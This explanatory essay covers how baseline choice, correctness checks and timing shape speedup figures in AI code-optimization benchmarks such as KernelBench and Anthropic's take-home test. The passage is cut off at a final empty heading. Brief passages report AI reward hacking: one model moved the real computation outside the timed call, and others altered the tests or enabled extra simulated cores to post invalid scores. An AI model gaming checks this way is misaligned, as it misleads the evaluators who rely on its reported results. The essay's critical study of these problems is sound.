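# Baseline choice and the meaning of speedup figures in AI engineering benchmarks

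## What a speedup figure measures

Speedup is the running time of one piece of code divided by the running time of another that does the same job. Engineers have long used it to show how much a new processor or compiler improves performance. More recently, AI researchers have used it to grade AI agents, meaning language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. The agent gets working code and has to make it run faster without breaking it. Researchers report the speedup as a multiple, such as 4x if the new code takes a quarter of the time.

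Speedup figures can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with the agent. The average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of tasks fell from 1.43x to 0.88x (slower than the baseline) when *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used a stronger baseline and checked the output more strictly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a speedup of about 52x for the company's own Claude Mythos Preview on a script that trains a small model. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't show that one model is sixty times better at optimizing code than the other.

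### Kernels and training runs

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or a few combined. *Intro to CUDA C++*, NVIDIA's guide to programming its GPUs, uses the addition of two lists of numbers as its example. For lists of 1,024 numbers, the program starts 1,024 threads in four blocks of 256. Each thread runs the same few lines of code, calculates its position in the list, and adds the pair of numbers at that position.

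Multiplying large matrices quickly is harder than adding lists because the threads need overlapping data and can spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. *Kernel Forge* (2026) lists thread organization, memory access, synchronization and data movement as things the programmer controls. Depending on these choices, one kernel can run many times faster than another that returns the same numbers.

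Many researchers never write a kernel and instead use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call ready-made ones. This is convenient but sometimes wasteful. *CuTeGen* (2026) explains that PyTorch in its ordinary mode launches a separate kernel for each operation in a sequence, so intermediate results are written to memory and then read back. A single "fused" kernel that performs the whole sequence avoids those transfers.

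A training run is the longer process that produces a model. The program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts that text (the loss), adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Each step calls many kernels, but the total time also depends on choices outside the kernels, such as how many steps to take and how to get data to the chips. In a training-optimization task, the agent must shorten the run while the trained model still meets a fixed standard. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs in the shortest time. According to METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

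AI developers care about speed because computing power is expensive and limits how many experiments they can run. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimated that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. It also guessed that a leading lab spends about five engineer-years on making each model architecture run efficiently for users. Slow kernels also distort research. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab presents *KernelBench*, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, with the story of a researcher whose promising new design runs five times slower than the standard one until somebody spends weeks writing kernels for it. An agent that could do that work overnight would speed up AI research, which is a large part of why METR and the labs run these tests.

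### Rewrite, run, time, repeat

The agent writes a candidate, compiles and runs it, compares its output with the original's, times it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. METR's 2025 kernel agent ran eight attempts at once. Whenever one finished, the system started a new attempt from either a finished attempt or the original code, taking speed into account in the choice. Most models got 300 attempts per kernel.

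The loop is slower and more expensive on training code. In METR's speedrun experiments, an agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 GPUs for its trials. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly permutations of a few settings. But it also studied the step times in its own training logs and rewrote the data-loading code. The speedrun's maintainer called that change the "coolest one" of the batch.

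An agent can always keep working, so its speedup depends on when somebody stops it. METR (2026), in a separate note on measuring agents, therefore treats a score such as a speedup as a function s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time used. If the curve has flattened, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. In the 2025 kernel tests, speedups were still growing at 200 to 300 attempts, so a bigger budget would probably have produced larger speedups from the same models.

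### The arithmetic

The formula is short:

speedup = running time of the baseline ÷ running time of the new code

A speedup figure is the baseline code's running time divided by the new code's running time. If the baseline takes 60 seconds and the new code takes 15, the speedup is 4x. A figure of 1x means no change, and anything below 1x means the new code is slower.

Successive speedups multiply. Suppose an agent cuts a job from 60 seconds to 20 (3x) and then from 20 to 5 (4x). The total speedup is 60 ÷ 5 = 12x, or 3 × 4, because the middle time cancels out. Small gains compound in the same way. METR found that speedrun contributions since January 2025 had together cut training time by 57 percent, though no single one cut it by more than 8 percent. Ten successive cuts of 8 percent would produce that reduction (0.92 to the tenth power is about 0.43), a speedup of about 2.3x.

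For quantities that multiply, the natural scale is the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the speedup. Going from 1x to 2x is one doubling and so is going from 25x to 50x. The share of time saved, 1 − 1/speedup, behaves quite differently:

| Speedup | New time for a 60-second job | Time saved | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 30 s | 50% | 1 |
| 4x | 15 s | 75% | 2 |
| 10x | 6 s | 90% | 3.3 |
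| 50x | 1.2 s | 98% | 5.6 |
| 100x | 0.6 s | 99% | 6.6 |

For a job that takes 60 seconds, the first doubling in speed saves 30 seconds, while going from 10x to 50x, more than two further doublings, saves 4.8. The value of that later increase depends on how the owner uses the time. A company with a fixed amount of work will see little change in its bill, but a research team that fills every free hour with more experiments can run five times as many.

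### The same final code at 50x and at 1.25x

Suppose two agents get the same job on the same hardware. One starts with careless code that takes 60 seconds to run, and the other starts with code that an engineer has already tuned to run in 1.5 seconds. Both finish with identical programs that run in 1.2 seconds. The first agent reports a speedup of 60 ÷ 1.2 = 50x, and the second reports 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25x.

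The two figures differ by a factor of 40 entirely because one agent started with code that took 60 seconds and the other with code that took 1.5. We can't tell from these figures whether the agents did equally well. The 50x agent may have retraced months of an engineer's work before it saved the last 0.3 seconds. Or the careless code may have had one simple mistake that the agent fixed in a minute, and all the difficulty lay in getting from 1.5 seconds to 1.2.

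Suppose also that no program could do this job in under 1 second on this hardware. The headroom is the gap between the starting code's running time and that limit. It is 59 seconds for the careless code and half a second for the tuned code, so no agent can exceed a speedup of 60x from the careless code or 1.5x from the tuned code. Real tasks also differ in headroom. *CuTeGen* points out that for some basic operations PyTorch already calls libraries that NVIDIA's engineers tuned by hand, which makes any speedup very hard to get. METR warned that its kernel tasks were much easier than real kernel engineering because they started from naive PyTorch.

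The baseline is often the starting code, but it does not have to be. A tester could give an agent the 60-second code and then time the result against the engineer's 1.5-second version. The speedup for the same result would then be 1.25x instead of 50x.

In *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, Hoefler and Belli (2017) sampled 120 papers from three leading computing conferences. Thirty-nine of the papers gave speedups, and 15 of those did not specify the performance of the base case. Hoefler and Belli recommend never reporting a ratio without the absolute values behind it. Stating that a runtime fell from 60 seconds to 1.2, or from 1.5 seconds to 1.2, lets readers see the baseline.

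### The other choices behind a figure

A reader who knows both running times also needs to know what counted as a valid result. The correctness check tests whether the faster code still does the required work. A loose check makes room for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score by exploiting the test instead of doing the intended task. Anthropic describes a case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on testing the model. The test timed one call in a training program. The model moved the real computation into a function that ran outside that call, so the measured time covered little more than a lookup. Anthropic excluded runs that failed validation from the scores and had people check the top-scoring ones. Without those steps, the average would have included a very large but false speedup.

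A speedup figure also depends on how programs are timed and how results are averaged across tasks. The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, so an agent that keeps its best result will select lucky runs. The logs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the speedrun showed progress, but it disappeared when METR re-timed their final programs. Speedups of 2x and 8x on two tasks have an ordinary average of 5x and a geometric mean (the square root of 2 × 8) of 4x. METR used the geometric mean, which averages the number of doublings, for its kernel results.

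A speedup multiple also doesn't show how hard it was to achieve, so some testers add a human reference time, the hours a skilled person needs, or is estimated to need, to reach a stated result on the same task. Anthropic counts any speedup above 4x on its training task as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. This single reference point can't be used to convert 50x into hours, because the later doublings may or may not be far harder than the early ones.

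### Ratio, trend and frontier

People read speedup results in three ways. The simplest is to take the ratio at face value. This is the right reading for the owner of the careless 60-second code, whose job now runs fifty times faster. It is a mistake to treat the 50x as a measure of the agent's skill, or to compare it with a figure from a task with different starting code.

Another way to read a speedup is to follow the trend across models on one task, with the same starting code and the same checks for every model. The baseline then cancels out of the comparison. If an older model cuts the 60-second job to 6 seconds and a newer one cuts it to 1.2, their speedups are 10x and 50x, and the newer model's code is five times faster. Against a 600-second baseline, the same programs score 100x and 500x, which is still a factor of five. Anthropic recommends reading its own result this way, across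 models and against a skilled person, and warns against anchoring on the absolute multiple. The comparison still depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. If both models had started from the 1.5-second code, with a floor of 1 second and the option of returning the original, their speedups could have differed by at most a factor of 1.5.

Another option is to ignore the starting point and measure the distance from the performance frontier, the best performance known or physically possible, in absolute units such as seconds. In the invented case, both agents finish at 1.2 seconds where 1 second is possible, so both are 0.2 seconds from the frontier, even though their speedups are 50x and 1.25x. Hoefler and Belli advise showing such upper bounds on performance wherever possible. METR has another reason to work near the frontier. Agents may find good solutions to "textbook"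 or "toy" problems and still be unable to improve code that experts have already optimized. But measuring this distance requires knowing where the frontier is, and for most code nobody does. Gains near the frontier are also small, often a percent or two, and easy to lose in timing noise.

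## How the starting code sets the size of the figure

Anthropic has used one optimization problem with two starting programs, a real version of the 50x and 1.25x example. The problem is a take-home test for engineers applying to the company's performance team, and more than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*.

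### Anthropic's hiring test

Candidates have to speed up a program that runs on an imaginary AI chip, which Hume simulated in Python. The simulator counts the clock cycles the program uses, so a speedup here is one cycle count divided by another. The chip can apply one instruction to several numbers at once and carry out several instructions in the same cycle, but the original starting program does neither.

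The first version of the test allowed four hours. In 2025 a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 beat almost everything people had produced within that limit. In response, Hume used Opus 4 to find the point where it began to struggle, wrote cleaner starting code that began at that point, and cut the time limit to two hours. When Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour human result, Anthropic retired the test and released it to the public.

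The public version goes back to slow starting code. Anthropic (2026) explains in the code repository that the two-hour version started at 18,532 cycles, 7.97 times faster than the code that the public gets. The public code takes 147,734 cycles, a figure that appears in the log of dmytro, in *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*. Anthropic's published results therefore have two possible baselines:

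| Result | Cycles | Speedup over 147,734 | Speedup over 18,532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 68.3x | 8.6x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 | 82.5x | 10.4x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's test system | 1,579 | 93.6x | 11.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 99.4x | 12.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 | 108.4x | 13.6x |

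According to Anthropic, all of these models worked on the two-hour version and started at 18,532 cycles. So did the person with the best two-hour result, who relied heavily on Claude 4. The person and the model therefore achieved a speedup of 10.4x. The 82.5x figure is arithmetically correct, but it includes a further factor of eight that was already in the code they received. That factor may not have been hard to find. The chip's vector instructions work on eight numbers at a time (sambhavg, 2026, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*), so one standard technique could account for most of it. Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown.

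Dmytro's experiment shows that programs with nearly the same final speed can have very different speedup figures. He gave the public code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a tool that repeatedly asks a model for rewrites and builds on the best ones. After 15 rounds, the program took 2,160 cycles, a speedup of 68.4x. Opus 4 had reached 2,164 cycles, but its speedup was 8.6x because it started from faster code.

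We can't simply convert every result from one starting point to the other, though. Hume writes that people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. A candidate who also had to find the first eightfold speedup would have less time for the rest, and might finish with well over 1,790 cycles. A slower start makes the multiple larger for any given final program, but it can also make the final program slower.

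The later gains in this test were harder than the early ones. In Hume's trial, Opus 4.5 fixed the obvious bottlenecks and met the hiring threshold in under an hour. It then concluded, as most human candidates do, that memory speed made further progress impossible, and it stopped. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a trick that avoids the limit. Going from 1,790 cycles to 1,363 is a 1.31x speedup whichever starting code is used, but it adds 26 to the multiple measured from the slower starting code and only 3 to the multiple measured from the faster one.

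Other solutions have run in fewer than 1,363 cycles. Sambhavg reached 1,218 in February 2026, and *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard run by the investment firm Paradigm, lists a single four-hour run of Claude Fable 5 at 999, a 148x speedup over the public starting code. Very high multiples on this test need checking. On the day of the release, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, or above about 114x, and all were invalid because a language model had changed the tests. In one example Anthropic describes, a model finds that the simulated chip has only one core switched on, treats this as a bug, and switches on more.

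### Optimizers and the untuned AdamW

Anthropic made its starting code slow on purpose, but in research on training optimizers, slow baselines seem mostly to have been an oversight. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of text, and the standard one for language models is AdamW. Researchers choose several settings for it, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. If the learning rate is too low, training takes longer without producing an error message, and a rival optimizer looks better in comparison.

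Many papers have reported that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They measured speedup in training data instead of time. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

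loss = α × D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data and α, B and β are constants. They then solved the equation for the amount of data AdamW would need to match a rival's loss, and divided it by the amount the rival had used. The ratio is close to a ratio of running times, because a well-written version of even the more complicated optimizers adds less than 10 percent to each step.

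Several of the earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast. This speedup was as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. An AI agent that received this recipe as starting code could therefore report a speedup of nearly 2x after editing a single line.

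To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals by the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the cycle until no change helped that much. The best speedup over the tuned AdamW was 1.4x. The published claim for an optimizer called Soap, also 1.4x, was among those that held up best. Its inventors had tuned AdamW separately before making the claim, which is good evidence that poor tuning explains much of the gap between claimed and measured speedups for other optimizers.

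Using the same settings for every optimizer doesn't solve the problem. Many optimizers use weight decay, which steadily pulls a model's parameters toward zero. The best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so a shared value would handicap one of them.

The speedups also shrank as the models grew. The fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

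Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed that trend. They suspected that the new optimizers were now the badly tuned ones, at least for large models, where a full search of the settings takes too much compute. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows, and applied suitable rules to AdamW and its rivals. Muon, Soap and Shampoo then kept a speedup of about 1.4x over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1x.

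That is a serious objection. Wen and colleagues had also extrapolated their settings to the 1.2-billion-parameter models, and the full search they used to check the extrapolation was for AdamW. Small tuning errors matter a great deal because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. Qiu and colleagues note that the exponent relating the two may be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.05) in estimated computing power.

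*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the original team, supports part of the objection. Muon with ordinary weight decay was again only about 10 percent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. But when the researchers held the overall size of each parameter matrix and each update constant, the speedup rose to 20 to 30 percent, and it grew with longer training. The earlier decline was therefore at least partly due to how researchers controlled parameter size. The experiments differ in architecture, data and batch size, so the remaining disagreement is hard to settle. At around a billion parameters, the advantage in these studies was between 1.1x and 1.4x, well below 2x.

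The dispute shows that careless tuning can distort a speedup in either direction. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of AdamW settings to tune for a strong baseline and recommends a comparable tuning budget for each optimizer. For an AI agent's result, the equivalent check is to ask how much of the speedup a routine search over the original program's settings would have produced.

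### The 100x GPU

The same mistake was common when scientists first moved their programs from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs. Studies from the late 2000s reported that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared an NVIDIA GTX 280 GPU with an Intel Core i7-960 CPU on 14 kernels, using code tuned for each chip or the best versions available. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average, and the CPU was faster on two of the kernels.

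Some claims shrank far more than the average suggests. The speedup for a fluid simulation fell from 114x to 5x, and the speedup for an option-pricing method fell from 50x to 1.8x. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the choice of chips, since some studies had compared a powerful GPU with a laptop CPU. But many had also compared optimized GPU code with unoptimized CPU code. Spreading the work over all four CPU cores made most of the kernels three to four times faster. Rearranging the work to better use the CPU's fast local memory made sorting and searching another three to five times faster.

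We can check the fluid simulation's speedup against the hardware. Both tuned versions spent their time waiting for memory, and the GPU's memory could deliver data about 4.7 times as fast as the CPU's, so we should expect a speedup of about 5x. A speedup of 114x is far too large for memory speed to explain, so most of it must have come from something else.

Lee and colleagues all worked for Intel, which had an interest in the result. NVIDIA objected that Intel had tested a previous-generation GPU, TechSpot reported. The GPU dated from June 2008 and the CPU from October 2009, according to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs*. A newer GPU would probably have raised the 2.5x average. But Lee and colleagues also left out the time taken to move data to and from the GPU, which favored NVIDIA. Neither point makes a comparison fair when only one side's code is optimized.

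### Naive, typical or expert code

The designer of a benchmark for AI agents has to decide how good the starting code should be. Naive code is the plainest program that gives the right answer, like the starting code in the public version of Anthropic's test. A benchmark that starts from naive code measures how many standard techniques an agent can find and combine, and the result is directly useful to a scientist who has written a slow script and has no engineer to help. But the size of the speedup is partly arbitrary, because any waste that every agent would remove raises every score. Readers may also assume that a professional's code has the same waste.

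A designer can instead start from code that competent people already run. *ISO-Bench* (2026) describes two benchmarks of this kind, GSO and SWE-fficiency, which take tasks from real software projects and compare an agent's changes with those of human experts. This better shows what an agent could do for the people who maintain such software. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that an optimization agent reached average speedups of up to about 2.7x on a subset of SWE-fficiency with a budget of $5 per task, and 4.0x with $10. These speedups are much smaller than those from Anthropic's naive start, though the tasks may be more useful.

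Using typical code as the baseline has its own problems. One project may have been tuned for years and another not at all, so a 3x speedup in the first can be harder to achieve than 10x in the second. The choice of tasks also matters. If designers pick places where an expert has already found an improvement, they know that the code can be made faster, while an agent working on ordinary code might find nothing to improve. A respectable speedup can also be far below what an expert achieves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 498 tasks in which agents achieved less than 0.23 of the expert's speedup. At that fraction, if an expert made a program 10 times faster, an agent's speedup would be less than 2.3x.

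Starting from expert code is the hardest test. Any real improvement adds to what skilled people had already done, so this baseline is the most relevant one for judging whether AI can push a field forward. But most scores will be close to 1x, as the small steps of the NanoGPT speedrun suggest. An agent that knows nothing about optimization may score the same as one that could do most of an expert's job, because both may return the original program.

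Problems that are hard for an expert are not always hard for a model. To replace his test, Hume chose one of the trickiest kernel problems he had solved at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved it too, once he gave it more time to think. He concluded that engineers on many kinds of hardware had struggled with the same problem, so the model had plenty of examples to draw on. Hume eventually switched to puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set. These were less like the real job, but they separated strong candidates from the model.

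The best argument for weak starting code is that it leaves room to tell models apart. Hume wanted a wide spread of scores and enough depth that even strong candidates would not finish everything, and he avoided problems that depend on a single insight. Naive code suits these aims because a beginner can make some progress and an expert can make much more. Anthropic could record a rise from about 3x to about 52x on its training-code test only because the starting code could be sped up by at least that much.

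A slow start is useful, however, only while some of the models get stuck there. Once every serious contestant finds the first factor of eight, it multiplies all their scores equally and no longer separates them. Hume could therefore cut it from the two-hour version without losing information about strong candidates. For the same reason, he also removed a step that used several cores, which Claude had already solved. A slow start may still suit a benchmark for both weak and strong models, as long as its users don't treat the extra factor as an achievement of the strongest ones.

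Designers can also start agents from weak code and compare the results with an expert's. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) does this for 1,854 tasks, running the baseline, an expert reference and the agent's program under the same conditions. It reports how often the agent's program beats the baseline, how often it beats the expert reference, and how often it closes at least 80 percent of the gap between the two. This makes it much clearer whether a large speedup over the baseline comes close to expert performance.

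Even the share of the gap closed depends on the starting code. Suppose we use the 999-cycle program as the reference for Anthropic's test and measure the gap in cycles. A program that takes 1,790 cycles closes 99.5 percent of the gap from the public start and 95.5 percent from the two-hour start. From the public start, an agent would pass the 80 percent mark at about 30,300 cycles, with a program much slower than the one two-hour candidates started with. Comparing the agent's program directly with the reference avoids this problem, because 1,790 cycles is 1.8 times the reference whichever code the agent started with.

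## What a GPU kernel should be timed against

An agent's GPU kernel can be timed against several references. One is a PyTorch program, whose speed depends on the settings it runs under. Others are the fast kernels that NVIDIA's engineers have already written for common operations, and the minimum time the hardware allows. The same kernel can be many times faster than one of these references and slower than another.

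### KernelBench

Many published speedups for AI-written kernels come from KernelBench, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released in February 2025. Its 250 problems fall into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 sequences of three to six operations, which a model can try to fuse into one kernel. Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures, such as AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

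Each problem is a short PyTorch program with inputs of a fixed size. The model has to write a version that produces the same output, and it can replace any of the operations with its own kernels and leave the rest to PyTorch. The test program compares the outputs on five random inputs. It then runs each version 100 times, after three warm-up runs, and divides the original program's average time by the new version's.

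In KernelBench, the PyTorch program both defines the correct output and serves as the baseline. It works well as a definition because it is short and easy to read. But nobody wrote it to be fast, and most of the disputes about KernelBench speedups come from using it as a baseline anyway.

The size of a problem also matters, because starting a kernel takes a small amount of time however little work the kernel does. KernelBench's ReLU problem, which replaces negative numbers with zero, originally took only 0.013 milliseconds (ms) on an H100 GPU. In such a short run, startup time can make up most of both the baseline's time and the new kernel's, hiding the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged these problems, so ReLU now takes 6.97 ms. The target for Levels 1 and 2 is between 1 and 15 ms.

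### One line of PyTorch

The weakest common baseline is PyTorch in its default "eager" mode, running a separate kernel for each operation in full 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). FP32 stores a number's digits (the mantissa) in 23 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision.

NVIDIA GPUs since the A100 can multiply FP32 matrices faster if the user accepts less precision. They do this with Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. The format they use, TF32, covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only 10 bits of the mantissa, or about three decimal digits. A PyTorch user can switch on TF32 with one line of code, and large matrix multiplications then run up to eight times faster.

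Suppose a multiplication takes 8 ms in FP32 and 2 ms in TF32. An agent that switches on TF32 without writing a kernel gets a 4x speedup over the FP32 baseline. If the baseline already uses TF32, the same change gives 1x.

*KernelBench-Verified*, by researchers from Meta and Stanford, measured how much this setting matters. In May 2026 the researchers gave the standard KernelBench prompt to seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote five independent answers per problem, with no chance to test or revise them, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They timed the kernels on H200 GPUs and took the geometric mean of the speedups.

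GPT-5.5's speedup was 1.43x against the FP32 baseline with the original correctness check, and 0.88x against a TF32 baseline with a stricter check that used hidden inputs. In the second setup, none of the seven models reached 1x at any level.

The baseline caused most of the drop at Level 2. Switching it to TF32 lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85x. At Level 1, the hidden inputs came first in the breakdown and lowered the average speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x. The TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90x.

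TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions (the sliding filters in image models), so activation functions, normalizations and losses run no faster. The new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 problems: 16 at Level 1, 37 at Level 2 and 6 at Level 3.

A minority of problems can move the average this far because the change in each is so large. GPT-5.5's drop at Level 2 means the baselines there became 1.9 times faster on average. If the 37 affected problems had caused the whole drop, their baselines would have become more than five times faster. That is possible with TF32, though smaller changes on other problems probably contributed.

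### Whether TF32 is a fair opponent

A TF32 baseline makes sense for users who can accept TF32's precision, because enabling TF32 takes one line of code. Users who want a faster program would try that before turning to a custom kernel, so a kernel that only matches the baseline has no practical value to them.

The models in this study received an FP32 program and had to match its output, with no indication in the prompt that their kernels would be timed against a lower-precision baseline. A model that took the task literally kept its multiplications in FP32, and its kernel was slower than the less precise baseline.

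One Level 2 problem, a matrix multiplication followed by four quicker steps, shows how large this handicap can be. GPT-5.5 fused the quicker steps, left the multiplication to NVIDIA's library, and had a speedup of 0.21x against the TF32 baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* attributes this to the multiplication taking most of the time, so that fusion saves little. That would explain a speedup near 1x, but not a program nearly five times slower than the baseline. The paper estimates that the baseline takes about 0.95 ms, including 0.8 ms for the multiplication, which means GPT-5.5's version took about 4.5 ms. The most likely reason is that its multiplication ran in FP32 while the baseline's ran in TF32. The paper acknowledges that its baseline penalizes models for leaving multiplications to the library.

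The fall from 1.67x to 0.88x has two causes. Some kernels had lowered the precision and no longer got credit for it. Others had kept full precision and were now timed against a faster baseline. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so we can't tell how much of the original 1.67x came from lowering the precision.

The TF32 baseline might fail the test that the kernels have to pass. In *KernelOPT*, Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) warn their planning agent that TF32 errors exceed 0.001, the tolerance *KernelBench-Verified* uses for FP32 problems, when the sums in a matrix multiplication have more than 512 terms. The warning is a rule of thumb. Their instructions to the kernel-writing agent recommend TF32 for some matrix multiplications, and some TF32 kernels pass such tests. A fair comparison should still put the baseline through the same test.

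*KernelBench-Verified* avoids the mismatch in a second experiment. It repeats the test in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs on Tensor Cores by default, and this time the prompt tells the models which precision to optimize for. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x at Level 2 and 1.12x at Level 3, but still only 0.90x at Level 1. On the problem where it had scored 0.21x, it scored 1.70x.

*KernelBench-Verified* attributes the improvement to the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. BF16 multiplications take half as long as TF32 ones, so the memory traffic that fusion avoids becomes a larger share of the running time. That must help, but using the same precision for the kernel and the baseline probably helps at least as much. However, the two averages cover somewhat different problems, because GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5 percent of the Level 2 problems in BF16, compared with 99 percent before.

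A benchmark can also require FP32 on both sides and enforce it. *CuTeGen* inspected every kernel by hand and excluded speedups that came from lower precision. It found no violations by its own agent, whose prompts said to preserve precision. For a rival agent, CudaForge, 24 percent of the reported speedups came from kernels that used lower precision, and many such kernels can pass KernelBench's numerical check. Without this kind of audit, an FP32 baseline therefore rewards a loss of precision that the user may not want.

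### What single answers leave out

The models in *KernelBench-Verified* had no feedback from a compiler or a timer, though people writing fast kernels normally use both. Such feedback made a large difference even to early 2025 models. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that DeepSeek-R1 beat eager PyTorch on 36 percent of Level 2 problems with one attempt, and on 72 percent after ten rounds with error messages and timing data.

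The 0.88x average also includes every correct kernel, however slow. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 53 percent of the problems. A user would install those kernels and keep PyTorch for everything else, which would give an average above 1x. In *CuTeGen*'s tests, this fallback to PyTorch raised the average speedup over eager PyTorch from 1.71x to 2.16x, and CudaForge's from 0.89x to 1.45x. Averages from studies that treat failures differently are not comparable, even if the studies share a baseline.

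In the study, single answers from models available in May 2026 did not, on average, beat PyTorch with TF32 on one type of GPU. This result provides little evidence about what agents can do with time to test their work.

### The compiler and the vendor's libraries

PyTorch also has a compiler, torch.compile, which examines the whole program, combines operations where its rules allow, and generates new kernels. Its max-autotune setting also tries many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Poddar and colleagues found that torch.compile with max-autotune was on average 1.22 times faster than eager mode at Level 1, 1.56 times at Level 2 and 1.43 times at Level 3. An agent's speedup over eager mode may therefore include a large gain that the user could have got from torch.compile alone.

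The compiler is not the stronger baseline on every problem, though. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab compared the same kernels, written by OpenAI's o1, with several baselines. The figures are the share of problems on which o1's kernel was correct and faster:

| Baseline | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager PyTorch | 10% | 24% |
| torch.compile, default setting | 28% | 19% |
| torch.compile, max-autotune | 34% | 8% |

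At Level 2 the compiler fuses operations well, and o1's share of wins fell by two thirds. At Level 1 there is little to fuse, and compiled code has a small overhead each time it runs. On very short problems this overhead made compiled code slower than eager mode, so o1 appeared to do better against compiled code. The larger problems in v0.1 should reduce this effect. A tester can remove it by timing both modes and using the faster one as the baseline for each problem.

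*KernelBench-Verified* did not use torch.compile as a baseline. It gives three reasons: the compiler fails on some kinds of program, the standard KernelBench test uses eager mode, and beating a compiler is a different question from beating ordinary PyTorch. It adds that the choice favored the models. The first reason is weak for this benchmark, since Poddar and colleagues used torch.compile as their main baseline across all 250 problems. The third depends on the purpose of the comparison, and anyone deciding whether to use an AI-written kernel would want to know whether the free compiler's code is just as fast.

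Vendor libraries are the hand-tuned libraries that eager PyTorch already calls for basic operations. NVIDIA's are cuBLAS for matrix operations and cuDNN for neural networks. They are not always a stronger baseline than the compiler. For a single large matrix multiplication, the eager baseline is essentially cuBLAS, and with TF32 switched on it is close to the best that NVIDIA's engineers could do at that precision. On most matrix shapes, neither *CuTeGen* nor CudaForge could beat it. On convolutions, CuTeGen averaged 0.61x.

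A fast library can still be a weak baseline if the program calls a function that does unnecessary work. One Level 1 problem multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except along one diagonal. The result is the original matrix with each row scaled by one number, but the PyTorch program runs a full multiplication, including all the zeros. For matrices with N rows and N columns, that takes about 2N³ operations when N² would be enough. The reported speedups for AI-written kernels that scale the rows directly are 13x in the original KernelBench paper, 16x in *CuTeGen* and 89x in Poddar and colleagues' tests. These figures differ because the problem sizes, GPUs and baselines differ.

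### Agents against stronger baselines

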